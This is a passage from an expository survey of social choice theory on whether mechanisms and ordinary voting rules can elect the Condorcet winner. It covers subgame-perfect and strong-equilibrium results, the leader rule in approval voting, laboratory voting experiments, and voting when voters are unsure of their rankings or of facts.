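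The proof starts from the bad Nash equilibria that the refinement was supposed to remove. In state A, one of them leads to b because voter 2 intends to choose c over a in the second vote. This intention is foolish if voter 2 is certain that the state is A. But if voter 2 has a slight doubt and a unexpectedly wins the first vote, voter 2 may take this as evidence that the state is Z, in which c is better than a. The intention is then reasonable, and the bad equilibrium survives.

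But here voter 2 has to learn their own ranking from other people's votes. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. This objection is convincing for votes on matters of taste, but less so when voters rank policies by their likely effects, since another member's vote may reveal something about those effects.

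### Laboratory tests

Most experiments on subgame-perfect mechanisms involve trade between two people rather than voting. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a mechanism of the Moore-Repullo type. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the goal is a price of half that value. The buyer announces "high" and pays 35, or announces "low" and pays 10. The seller may challenge either announcement. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives a new offer, at a price of 25 after "low" and 75 after "high". If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 25 and the good is destroyed.

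Suppose the good is worth 70. If the buyer lies and the seller challenges, the buyer will accept the new offer and end up with 70 − 25 − 25 = 20. The seller gets 50 by challenging the lie and only 10 otherwise, so a rational seller challenges. After an honest announcement, the buyer would refuse the new offer, so a rational seller does not challenge. The honest buyer therefore keeps 35, which is more than the 20 from lying.

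The later stages went almost exactly as predicted. Sellers challenged more than 90 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of honest announcements. Buyers accepted the new offer more than 90 percent of the time after a lie and never after telling the truth. Yet buyers with a high-value good lied more than 30 percent of the time. Many feared that the seller would challenge an honest announcement, which would lose them 25. With these payoffs, a buyer who is sure that a lie will be challenged should still lie if the chance of a challenge after telling the truth is more than one in four.

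When the researchers gave buyers and sellers signals that were right only 90 or 95 percent of the time, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not decline with experience. Signals that were right 99 percent of the time led to about as much lying as 95 percent signals. When sellers could no longer challenge a "high" announcement, lying fell sharply if signals were always right but remained common if they were sometimes wrong.

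The experiment also gives some support to Dutta and Sen's assumption. Most buyers who told the truth believed that lying would have earned them more, so their preference for honesty was stronger than partial honesty requires.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas in which Abreu-Matsushima mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages performed worse than one with 4 stages, even though theory predicted honesty only in the longer versions. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, also found that large fines provoke people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. They designed a mechanism that takes this into account and achieved high rates of honesty. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, report that their mechanism produced more honesty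 and efficiency than several earlier ones, and that people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

### Recent work

*Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) points out that when a rule allows several outcomes, Moore and Repullo's general mechanism requires participants to announce one of them together, but nothing helps them agree on which. Voters would face the same difficulty with the top cycle in state Z, where each of the three voters has a different favourite. The paper's mechanism avoids this by letting the last mover choose the outcome at prices that others have posted. A committee without money would need some other way to discipline the last mover.

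Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, present a mechanism without money for two people with opposed interests. They measure how good an outcome is for a person by the share of all outcomes that the person likes no better, and look for the outcome that is best for whichever person does worse. The first person offers a set of outcomes. The second either picks an outcome from it or replies with another set at least as large, from which the first must pick.

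Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, the first person wants 0 and the second wants 1. If the first offers everything from 0 to s, the second can either take s or reply with everything from 1 − s to 1, from which the first will pick 1 − s. The second chooses whichever of s and 1 − s is larger, so the first does best with s = 1/2, which is then the outcome. The mechanism has no integer game, lottery or fine, and its subgame-perfect equilibria lead to exactly the compromises that the planner wants. With two voters, though, a Condorcet winner exists only when both have the same favourite, so the mechanism deals with a conflict in which majority rule picks no winner.

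## Do ordinary voting rules reach the Condorcet winner when voters coordinate?

Few electorates would accept a mechanism with integer games, so it matters whether the rules they already use can also elect the Condorcet winner. Plurality rule often fails to do so when everyone votes honestly. But if enough voters together abandon favourites who have no chance, the Condorcet winner can win under plurality and several other familiar rules.

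### Too many Nash equilibria

Suppose 100 voters all vote for d under plurality, although 99 of them rank it last. This is a Nash equilibrium because, as in a majority vote between two options, no single voter can change a unanimous result. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, points out that any lead of three votes gives a Nash equilibrium under plurality. A voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the lead by only two.

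We can exclude the first example by assuming that nobody casts a weakly dominated vote, such as a vote for their last choice, but other bad equilibria survive. Suppose the 100 voters hold the three rankings of state A: 30 have abc, 36 have bac and 34 have cab. The Condorcet winner is a, which beats b by 64 to 36 and c by 66 to 34, but a has the fewest first choices. If everyone expects the contest to be between b and c, the 30 voters who rank a first will vote for b, because they prefer it to c. Then b wins by 66 votes to 34 and a gets none, as everyone expected.

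Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, connect this to Duverger's law, the observation that plurality elections tend to leave two serious candidates. With three candidates, any two can receive all the votes in equilibrium, so the Condorcet winner may be left out.

### Strong equilibrium

In the example, the 64 voters who prefer a to b could all vote for a, and a would win. A strong equilibrium is a combination of ballots that leaves no such opportunity, meaning that no group of voters, of any size, can change its ballots so that every member gains.

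Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, illustrate the idea with a story from Rowland Hill, who taught at his father's school. His pupils elected a committee by standing next to the boy they liked best. Boys in the largest groups soon saw that their favourite did not need them all, and some went to help another candidate. Supporters of candidates with no chance moved to their next choice. If pupils elected a single boy this way, they would stop moving only at a strong equilibrium of plurality voting.

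With one voter for each ranking in state A, everyone voting for a is a strong equilibrium, because only voter 2 prefers b to a, only voter 3 prefers c to a, and neither can elect anyone alone. Everyone voting for b is not a strong equilibrium, because voters 1 and 3 would both gain by switching to a.

State Z has no strong equilibrium, because whichever alternative wins, two of the three voters prefer the same rival and have enough votes to elect it.

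### Sertel and Sanver's theorem

Sertel and Sanver generalise the Condorcet winner by varying the size of the majority needed to defeat it. With n voters, x is an (n, q)-Condorcet winner if there is no rival that q or more voters prefer to x, which is what Greenberg means by unbeaten at threshold q. If n is odd and q is a bare majority, x is the Condorcet winner.

Their theorem covers rules that treat all voters alike and pick any alternative that everyone ranks first. It uses two numbers that describe how much power a rule gives to groups:

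- r is the size of the smallest group that can ever elect some alternative when everyone outside the group ranks the same other alternative first.
- s is the smallest size at which a group can elect any alternative it likes, whatever the others do.

Every (n, r)-Condorcet winner is then a strong equilibrium outcome, and every strong equilibrium outcome is an (n, s)-Condorcet winner.

For the first half, let x be an (n, r)-Condorcet winner and suppose everyone ranks x first on the ballot, so x wins. Any group whose members all prefer y to x has fewer than r members, which is too few to elect y when everyone else ranks x first. For the second half, suppose x wins in a strong equilibrium but s voters prefer y to x. Those voters could elect y whatever the others do, which contradicts the definition of a strong equilibrium.

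Under plurality with an odd number of voters, r and s both equal a bare majority, so the strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly the Condorcet winners. The same is true of plurality with a runoff, the single transferable vote and any other rule that treats voters alike and elects whoever more than half of them rank first. With an even number of voters, every Condorcet winner is a strong equilibrium outcome, and every strong equilibrium outcome is at least a weak Condorcet winner. *Voting games of resolute social choice correspondences*, by Ertemel, Kutlu and Sanver, later extended the theorem to rules that choose a set of compatible outcomes.

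None of these rules is a Condorcet extension, but each of them implements the Condorcet function in strong equilibrium if every state has a Condorcet winner. The planner therefore needs no special mechanism, as long as voters can coordinate in this way.

The Borda count is different, because r can be as low as about n/m with m alternatives. Suppose five of nine voters rank a first and the other four rank it last, below b and c. Each of the five can put a ahead of its two rivals by at most three points in total (two over one and one over the other), or 15 points for all five. So among these voters, a leads either b or c by at most seven points. The other four can rank that rival first and a last, which gives the rival eight points more than a. Then a loses and all four gain, so no strong equilibrium elects a, although a majority ranks it first.

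### States without a winner, and broken promises

With an odd number of voters and a rule like plurality, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In state Z the rule still elects someone, but the theory does not predict who.

Strong equilibrium also assumes that members of a group keep their promises. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium drops this assumption and considers only agreements that no member or smaller group within the coalition would want to break. Sertel and Sanver show that the Condorcet winner can then lose. In state A, suppose that all three voters vote for b under plurality and that c wins any tie. Voters 1 and 3 could agree to vote for a. But once voter 1 has switched, voter 3 does better by voting for c, which creates a three-way tie and elects c, voter 3's favourite. Voter 1 foresees this and refuses the deal, so b wins. In a similar example,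 state Z has a coalition-proof equilibrium.

### Approval voting and the leader rule

In approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A voter can therefore approve a compromise candidate as well as a favourite. Laslier asks which candidates voters in a large electorate should approve if they know roughly how many approvals each candidate will get.

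He assumes that every approval has the same small chance of going unrecorded, independently of all the others. A ballot matters only if the leading candidates are within a vote of each other. As the electorate grows, some near-ties become vastly more likely than others. Any given candidate other than the leader is most likely to be in a near-tie with the leader, and the leader is most likely to be in one with the runner-up. Ties among three or more candidates become negligible. The best ballot then follows a simple recipe, which Laslier (2009), in *The Leader Rule*, named after the leading candidate:

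- Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected leader.
- Approve the leader only if you prefer the leader to the expected runner-up.

In the example with 100 voters, suppose the first poll counts only first choices, so b leads with 36, c has 34 and a has 30. If everyone follows the leader rule from then on, the next three rounds go as follows.

| Expected order | 30 voters with abc approve | 36 voters with bac approve | 34 voters with cab approve | Approvals for a, b, c |
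|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | a and b | b | c and a | 64, 66, 34 |
| b, a, c | a | b | c and a | 64, 36, 34 |
| a, b, c | a | b | c and a | 64, 36, 34 |

Candidate a already leads in the second row and still leads in the third. Under plurality, the same first poll would have eliminated a.

In general, every voter approves exactly one of the leader and the runner-up, so their shares add up to 100 percent and the runner-up has less than half. Each candidate other than the leader gets approvals from exactly those voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. These shares are all below half, so a majority prefers the leader to each other candidate. An equilibrium without ties therefore elects the Condorcet winner. Such an equilibrium exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner with a unique closest rival. If there is no Condorcet winner, no such equilibrium exists, because whichever candidate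 is expected to lead, a majority prefers another.

### When approval voting fails

The result can fail in small groups. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006), in *Approval voting*, give an example with three voters and four candidates. Each voter has a different favourite, worth 10 to them, and values the other two voters' favourites at 1 and 0. All three rank the fourth candidate second, with a value of 3, which makes that candidate the Condorcet winner. If all three approve only their favourites, a lottery among those three candidates decides. The lottery is worth 11/3 to each voter, more than the 3 they would get from the Condorcet winner. Repeatedly discarding weakly dominated ballots leaves only this outcome, in which the Condorcet winner gets no approvals.

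In large electorates, the weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If turnout is uncertain, a voter who approves two candidates either adds to both totals or stays home and adds to neither, so the totals move together. The most likely near-tie may then not involve the two candidates with the most expected approvals. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* uses a model with random turnout and finds an equilibrium in which a candidate loses despite being the first choice of more than half the voters.

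Durand and colleagues examined how often this happens with three candidates. They proved that if there is a Condorcet winner and every ranking has some supporters, at least one equilibrium elects that candidate. They then simulated campaigns in which some voters change their ballots after each poll. The Condorcet winner, when there was one, won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting and 66.1 percent under plurality. Approval voting still did clearly better than plurality when half the voters always approved only their favourite.

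The figure for plurality depends heavily on the first poll, which the simulations drew at random, independently of voters' preferences. The two candidates that poll made most likely to nearly tie remained the only serious contenders, and the Condorcet winner was not one of them a third of the time. A real first poll would reflect preferences, which would help a Condorcet winner whom many voters rank first, but not one whom few do.

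### Experiments with divided majorities

Laboratory tests usually pit a united minority against a majority that has to agree on a candidate. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996) used groups of 14 voters. Four preferred Orange, then Green, then Blue, and four preferred Green, then Orange, then Blue. The other six wanted Blue and did not care which of the others won. Everyone knew these preferences, and each group voted eight times. Blue loses to either rival by eight votes to six, but wins under plurality if everyone votes for their favorite.

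Without polls, Blue, the worst candidate, won 26 percent of elections under plurality, 19 percent under approval voting and 10 percent under the Borda count. With a poll before each election, the figures were 20, 15 and 11 percent. The differences between the rules were at the edge of statistical significance. Because Orange and Green tie, the experiment has no strict Condorcet winner, but it shows how often voters avoid electing Blue.

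Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, ran elections with four candidates and seven voters. Two voters had the ranking ADCB, three had BDCA and two had CDAB. D is the Condorcet winner although nobody ranks it first, and B loses to every other candidate. Each group voted eight times with the same preferences, and participants joined three groups in turn. In some groups, members knew everyone's preferences. In others, they knew only their own preferences and the past results. The table gives the share of elections that each candidate won.

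| Rule | D wins, preferences known | D wins, preferences unknown | B wins, preferences known | B wins, preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 75% | 62% | 17% | 24% |
| Borda count | 73% | 72% | 7% | 9% |
| Plurality | 54% | 9% | 35% | 47% |

Under plurality, everyone voting for D is a strong equilibrium, and no other candidate can win in a strong equilibrium. The prediction that D wins did fairly well when participants knew the preferences and had some practice, since D won 75 percent of the last elections in the third group. It did badly when participants didn't know the preferences. Honest plurality ballots contain no votes for D, so past results gave these voters no sign that D was a good compromise. They learned to defeat B, but usually by uniting behind A or C. The Borda count needed the least coordination, because honest Borda ballots already elect D.

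### What coordination takes

The participants in Granic's experiment voted independently, so the experiment tested whether people can coordinate without making agreements. A committee whose members can talk should find it easier to reach a strong equilibrium. Millions of voters cannot negotiate with one another, so they have to rely on polls, parties and past elections to coordinate.

Polls can coordinate voters well even when nothing else distinguishes two candidates. In the 1996 plurality elections, one of the majority's two candidates led the other in 44 polls, and the leader won or tied 41 of those elections. In the four polls where they were level, Blue went on to win three times and tie once. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, had found that voters also tended to unite behind whichever majority candidate came first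 on the ballot. This defeats the minority's candidate, but ballot order does not indicate who the Condorcet winner is.

The type of poll also matters, because a poll of first choices does not show the support for a candidate like D, whom everyone ranks second. Granic suggests that where people are unwilling to replace plurality elections, polls could at least use approval or Borda questions. A runoff may not remove the need for coordination. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues observed similar levels of coordination under runoff and plurality rules.

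Parties can spare voters the need to coordinate by agreeing on a single candidate, but they may fail to do so. In the US presidential election of 1912, Theodore Roosevelt left the Republicans and ran against their nominee, William Howard Taft. Roosevelt received 27 percent of the popular vote and Taft 24 percent, and Woodrow Wilson won the presidency with 42 percent.

Repeating the election helps, but slowly if voters know little about one another. Granic's participants voted 24 times, far more often than a real electorate votes on a similar list of candidates. Even so, when participants did not know one another's preferences, D won only 38 percent of the final plurality elections.

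## What if the voters themselves do not know the state?

Under plurality, Granic's voters elected the Condorcet winner much less often when they did not know one another's rankings. Most mechanisms in earlier sections also rely on voters knowing the state. Slight doubts about it can bring back wrong outcomes that subgame-perfect mechanisms are meant to rule out.

Voters may know what they want but not what the others want. Or they may not know which option is better for them, because that depends on a fact they are unsure of, such as whether a tax will raise rents.

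### Voters who know only their own rankings

In the usual model, voters share a common prior, meaning they all start with the same probabilities for the possible states. Each voter then learns their own ranking and updates those probabilities. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each voter has a plan for what to do with each ranking they might have, and no voter expects to gain by departing from their own plan.

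Maskin and Sjöström describe two main conditions that a social choice function must satisfy to be implementable in this kind of equilibrium. One is Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be an equilibrium when the planner asks voters for their rankings and applies the function to their reports. This is necessary because, in any mechanism, a voter can act as if they had a different ranking.

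The Condorcet function satisfies this condition, whatever the voters believe, if their number is odd and all their rankings come from a known acyclic set. It can fail the condition on other families, including the one made up of states A, B and C. Voter 1 has the ranking acb only in state C, voter 2 has bac only in state A, and voter 3 has cba only in state B, so exactly one voter knows the state in each case. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that delivers all three Condorcet winners. The mechanism must also produce some outcome when voter 1 acts as planned for abc, voter 2 for bca and voter 3 for cab. As with the cyclic ballots in state Z, whatever that outcome is, there is one of the three states in which the voter who knows the state can gain by lying. If the outcome is a, for example, voter 1 gains in state C by acting as planned for abc.

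Therefore, no mechanism without lotteries can deliver the Condorcet winner in all three states. Maskin's canonical mechanism can do so when everyone knows the state, because two honest voters can contradict a liar. But here the two honest voters in state C cannot tell that voter 1 is lying.

The other condition is Bayesian monotonicity, the counterpart of Maskin monotonicity. It deals with deceptions, in which voters systematically act as if they had other rankings. If a deception would change the outcome, there must be an objection that some voter would gain from raising under the deception but would not gain from raising if everyone were honest.

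For example, suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority, and each is equally likely to prefer either, independently of the others. Everyone voting for b regardless of preference is an equilibrium. Now suppose a voter can instead ask the mechanism to choose a if both of the others vote for b, and b otherwise. Nobody gains by making this request when the others are honest, because a supporter of a would get a with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4, and a supporter of b would get b with probability 3/4 either way. But if the others always vote for b, a supporter of a who makes the request gets a for certain, so a mechanism that accepts such requests eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone votes for b.

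Matthew Jackson proved in 1991 that, with three or more voters, a rule can be implemented if it is incentive compatible and satisfies a condition that merges Bayesian monotonicity and no veto power. The mechanism may need infinitely many messages. Dutta and Sen found an example of this with only two alternatives and two possible types of each voter.

Bayesian monotonicity matters less if voters avoid weakly dominated actions. Palfrey and Srivastava showed in 1989 that, under mild assumptions and with three or more voters, every incentive compatible function then has a mechanism that implements it. When preferences are single-peaked on a known axis and the number of voters is odd, the median rule is enough, because reporting a false peak is weakly dominated and only honest reports remain.

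### Which beliefs make honesty optimal?

Expected utility depends on how strongly voters feel, which the planner may not know. In 1988, d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced a stricter condition called ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility. Honesty must maximise a voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking, as with strategy-proofness for lottery rules. But it only has to do so given the voter's beliefs and when everyone else reports honestly.

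*Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (2020) notes that a rule meets this condition for all possible beliefs exactly when it is strategy-proof. With at least three voters and three alternatives, no single-valued Condorcet extension defined on all profiles is strategy-proof, so each fails the condition for some beliefs. Majumdar and Sen's *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (2004) considers voters who think their own ranking carries no information about other people's. It proves that for almost all such independent beliefs, only dictatorships meet the condition among rules that, like Condorcet extensions, pick an alternative if everyone ranks it first. Uniform beliefs, under which all rankings are equally likely, are an exception that allows many rules.

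A rule for three voters shows why the exception is fragile. The rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise voter 1's favourite. Voter 1 ranks a first and considers whether to report abc or acb. This choice affects whether a wins in only two cases:

| Rankings of voters 2 and 3, in either order | Outcome if voter 1 reports abc | Outcome if voter 1 reports acb |
|---|---|---|
| bca and cab | a | c |
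| bac and cba | b | a |

For voter 1 to report a true ranking of abc honestly, the first case must be at least as likely as the second. Otherwise, voter 1 would report acb if they cared almost only about getting alternative a. If the true ranking is acb, the second case must be at least as likely as the first. When beliefs about the others do not depend on voter 1's ranking, both requirements hold only if the two cases are equally likely. Under uniform beliefs, each has a probability of 2/36. Almost any small change in beliefs breaks the equality.

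Correlated beliefs remove this difficulty, because a voter with abc can think the first case more likely while a voter with acb thinks the second more likely. Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, use a similar two-voter example to motivate their results. Under their definition of positive correlation, for any k, each voter thinks the others are more likely to all share the voter's own top k alternatives than to all have any other particular set of k alternatives at the top.

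They prove that a rule can make honesty optimal for some beliefs of this kind, and for all beliefs close to them, if the rule is neutral and a winning alternative still wins after it rises in one voter's ranking. The three-voter rule above meets both conditions, as does its equivalent for any number of voters and alternatives. A Condorcet extension can therefore make honesty optimal when beliefs are correlated, even if those beliefs differ slightly from the ones assumed.

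The theorem takes a rule and finds beliefs to match, but the planner cannot choose her voters' beliefs and has no guarantee that they will be suitable. Bhargava and colleagues also acknowledge that the beliefs they construct may not come from an exact common prior, though these beliefs can come as close to one as desired.

Another of their theorems characterised the suitable rules as those in which each gain from lying is offset by a single loss. Bose and Roy (2022), in *Correction to “Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs”*, found a counterexample showing that this condition is not necessary. Bose and Roy's weaker condition allows several cases together to offset the gain.

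Lotteries also help, at least with two voters. Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, found rules that satisfy the condition for typical independent beliefs and are not random dictatorships. These rules treat both voters alike and never select an alternative when both prefer another. But two voters have a Condorcet winner only when they share a favourite, and any such rule then picks it.

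### Voters who are unsure about a fact

Voters may not know their own rankings because they are unsure about a fact. The natural target is then the alternative that a majority would choose if everyone knew the fact. This is often called the informed majority decision, and with two options and no ties, it is the Condorcet winner of the true state.

*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) uses the example of a housing tax to show how a vote can miss this target. Landlords want the tax if it will raise rents, and tenants want it if it will lower them. Suppose there are 900 landlords and 100 tenants, and everyone initially thinks there is a 70 percent chance that rents will rise. Each resident then receives a private signal, "rise" or "fall". The signal is "rise" for 75 percent of residents if rents will in fact rise, and for 50 percent if rents will fall.

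By Bayes' rule, a resident who receives the signal "rise" puts the probability of a rise at 78 percent, and one who receives the signal "fall" still puts it at 54 percent. If mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, all landlords expect to benefit from the tax and all tenants expect to lose.

| | Rents will rise | Rents will fall |
|---|---|---|
| What landlords would want if they knew | accept | reject |
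| What tenants would want if they knew | reject | accept |
| Votes to accept, based on expected preferences | 900 | 900 |
| Informed majority decision | accept | reject |

If rents will fall, the tax passes by 900 votes to 100, but every resident would have voted the other way if they had known that rents would fall. Their signals together would have revealed it, since about 750 residents get the signal "rise" in one case and about 500 in the other.

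### When do large elections reach the informed choice?

These votes are a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because no single resident can change the result. But the landlords can do better together. Suppose that landlords with the signal "fall" vote to reject, and landlords with the signal "rise" vote to accept with probability 80 percent and otherwise to reject. If rents will rise, 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 percent of landlords vote to accept. If rents will fall, only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent do, so 60 percent vote to reject. In both cases, about 540 landlords vote for the option they would want if they knew whether rents will rise or fall, so that option gets a majority of the 1,000 residents however the tenants vote.

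Deng and colleagues show that no other common strategy guarantees the landlords a higher share of correct votes in both cases. The strategy works in a large electorate if 60 percent of the landlords make up more than half of all residents, which requires landlords to be more than 5/6 of the population. Above that threshold, there are approximate strong equilibria, in which no group can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its votes, and all of them almost certainly produce the informed majority decision. Below it, none exist. With 820 landlords and 180 tenants, for example, only about 492 landlords would vote correctly, so the tenants could defeat the tax when rents will rise by all voting to reject. The landlords could respond by voting to accept more often, but the tenants would then do better by voting to accept too, and so on.

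The outlook is better if every voter wants the option to match the fact in the same way. According to Deng and colleagues, strong equilibrium and reaching the informed choice then coincide in the limit of a very large electorate. But in a finite electorate, an exact strong equilibrium may not exist. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) gives examples of arbitrarily large electorates that have no such equilibrium and include partisans of both options.

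Most earlier work considers voters who act individually. An individual vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split, and such a split is evidence about the fact. Suppose everyone is a landlord, and 90 percent get the signal "rise" if rents will rise, while 40 percent get it if rents will fall. Voting by signal then gives the right result in both cases. But a near-tie is far more likely when the expected split is 40 to 60 than when it is 90 to 10. A landlord who considers only near-ties should therefore vote to reject, even with the signal "rise". David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks identified this problem in 1996.

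Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found that, as the electorate grows, the probability that equilibrium voting selects the option that would win if voters knew the state approaches one. In their model, voters differ in how strongly they lean towards either option, but the same evidence moves all of them in the same direction. Voters who lean strongly vote for the option they favour whatever their signals, while those in the middle vote according to their signals. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, object that voters would have to calculate where the middle group begins and ends, and know that everyone else does the same.

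In Sourav Bhattacharya's model, the same evidence can move voters in opposite directions, as it does landlords and tenants. His condition is that, whenever the evidence for a rise gets stronger, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch to accepting than away from it. Deng and colleagues describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for every symmetric Nash equilibrium to deliver the informed majority decision. The condition can fail even when a large majority of voters are landlords. It fails in the example with 900 landlords because nobody switches when the probability of a rise goes from 54 to 78 percent. It would also fail if most landlords changed their minds only when nearly certain, while tenants responded to moderate evidence.

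### Asking for signals and predictions

A planner can also ask voters directly for their information. Schoenebeck and Tao's example is a department deciding whether to hire a candidate who may be good or bad. Some members always want to accept, some always want to reject, and the rest want to accept only a good candidate. Members of the third group report whether their interview made them more or less inclined to accept. They also predict what share of the department will give a favourable answer, counting those who always want to accept.

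The mechanism treats members who always want to accept as giving a favourable answer and predicting 0 percent. It treats those who always want to reject as giving an unfavourable answer and predicting 100 percent. If either group is a majority, the department does what that group wants. Otherwise, the department hires the candidate if the share of favourable answers exceeds the median prediction.

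Suppose that 20 of 100 members always want to accept a candidate, 20 always want to reject, and 60 are undecided. Good and bad candidates are equally likely, and a good one impresses 90 percent of members while a bad one impresses 60 percent. A good candidate then gets about 74 favourable answers and a bad one about 56, so a majority vote based on these answers would hire both. Undecided members predict about 67 favourable answers if the candidate impressed them and 60 if not, so the median prediction is between 60 and 67. The mechanism hires the good candidate, whose 74 favourable answers exceed the median prediction, and rejects the bad one, whose 56 fall short of it. It builds on a method by Dražen Prelec and colleagues that selects the answer more people give than the group predicted.

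Schoenebeck and Tao prove that honesty is an approximate strong equilibrium, and that the probability of a wrong decision falls exponentially as the number of undecided members grows. Undecided members already get what they want by being honest. Members who always want to accept cannot help their side by lying, because the mechanism already counts their answers and predictions in the way most favourable to acceptance. The same is true, for rejection, of members who always want to reject, and the two groups cannot both gain from a joint lie.

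The members need to know how large each group is. Suppose a bad candidate impresses nobody and a good one impresses a sixth of the interviewers. If a third of the members always want to accept, they can pretend to be undecided, and half can claim to be impressed. A bad candidate then gets favourable answers from about a sixth of the department, just as a good candidate would if every member were really undecided. Schoenebeck and Tao use this case to prove that, when the group sizes are uncertain, no mechanism that treats voters alike can always be reliable in a symmetric approximate strong equilibrium.

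Deng and colleagues adapted the idea to voters with opposed interests. In the housing example, each resident reports whether they are a landlord or a tenant, their signal, and a cut-off for judging whether rents will fall. The planner uses the median reported cut-off, and with these signals the correct cut-off is 40 percent. If more than 40 percent of residents report the signal "fall", she concludes that rents will fall and chooses the option that the larger group, landlords or tenants, wants in that case.

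With 820 landlords, this mechanism succeeds, whereas majority voting has no strong equilibrium. If rents will rise and all 180 tenants claim the signal "fall", there are about 205 + 180 = 385 reports of "fall", which is below 400. If rents will fall and all the tenants claim the signal "rise", there are about 410 reports of "fall", which is above 400. With 780 landlords, either lie would succeed. The exact threshold for the majority's share is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the frequencies of the signal "rise" in the two cases. Here Δ is 0.25, so the threshold is 80 percent. It approaches unanimity as the signals get weaker. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no mechanism that treats voters alike can do better.

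### Paying voters to become informed

So far, voters have received their signals for free. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) study people who must pay to learn how much an option is worth to them. A planner recruits a random committee from a large population and chooses whether to adopt a policy. She wants the choice with the highest average value, which may not be the majority's choice if some people care more than others.

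They compare mechanisms with two benchmarks. The ex-post benchmark is what the planner could achieve if she knew the true distribution of values, and the ex-ante benchmark is the best she could do knowing only the committee's prior. Their main assumption is that each member can learn their own value at a finite cost, and that acquiring one piece of information does not prevent them from acquiring others. The planner need not know the distribution of values or the cost of learning, but she can recruit as many members and spend as much money as she likes.

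Under these assumptions, some sequence of mechanisms for increasingly large committees meets the ex-ante benchmark in all equilibria and the ex-post benchmark in at least some equilibria. Ordinary majority voting can fail even the ex-ante benchmark.

The general construction involves buying votes. Camara and colleagues offer a simpler version for the case where every voter gains or loses the same amount, and each can learn either exactly whether they gain or lose, or nothing. The average payoff is then highest for the option the majority would prefer if informed. Voters predict the result of a majority vote, then vote, and receive large rewards for accurate predictions. With a small probability, one randomly chosen voter's vote decides the outcome, so every vote has some chance of mattering.

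For example, suppose the policy is equally likely to benefit 70 percent of people or 40 percent. If the others learn their values, about 70 or 40 percent of them will vote for the policy. Members who learn that they would benefit can then raise their estimate of the probability that 70 percent benefit from 50 to 64 percent. A large enough reward for a correct bet on the result makes learning worthwhile, and the committee adopts the policy only when a majority benefits. In another equilibrium, nobody learns anything. Everyone votes for the policy because they have a 55 percent chance of benefiting, and information would not improve anyone's bet because the result is already predictable. This equilibrium meets only the ex-ante benchmark.

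The rewards also encourage honest voting. If a close result would tell members something about their own values, then learning those values would help them predict the result, so they have a reason to do it. Once members know their values, they have no reason to vote against them.

Camara and colleagues point out that Schoenebeck and Tao's mechanism does not require that voters can learn their own values, but it relies on a particular signal structure and has several equilibria. Camara and colleagues' own results do not guarantee the majority's choice when some people care more than others. They also study a related problem, in which a planner wants to estimate how many people value a product above a given price, and prove that no mechanism can guarantee even the ex-ante benchmark in every equilibrium. Counting supporters may therefore be harder than estimating an average.

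### Three or more options

The results about voters who know their own rankings cover any number of alternatives, but nearly all the work on uncertain facts covers only two. Schoenebeck and Tao extend their mechanism to more than two signals and, in large electorates, to more than two possible facts. Barelli and colleagues, whom Deng and colleagues cite, characterise when voters with common interests can reach the informed choice with many facts and signals. Adding alternatives is harder because, as Schoenebeck and Tao note, their use of the median does not carry over directly, Prelec's approach runs into impossibility results, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

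With three options, voters' uncertainty can also create a majority cycle. Suppose voters know only that states A, B and C are equally likely, and do not know even their own rankings. Each voter assigns a utility of 1 to their first choice, u to their second and 0 to their last, with u between 0 and 1. Voter 1 ranks a first in every state, b second in A and B, and c second in C. Voter 1's expected utilities are therefore 1 for a, 2u/3 for b and u/3 for c, which gives the ranking abc. The same calculation gives bca for voter 2 and cab for voter 3. These are the rankings of state Z, which form a majority cycle, even though A, B and C each have a Condorcet winner.
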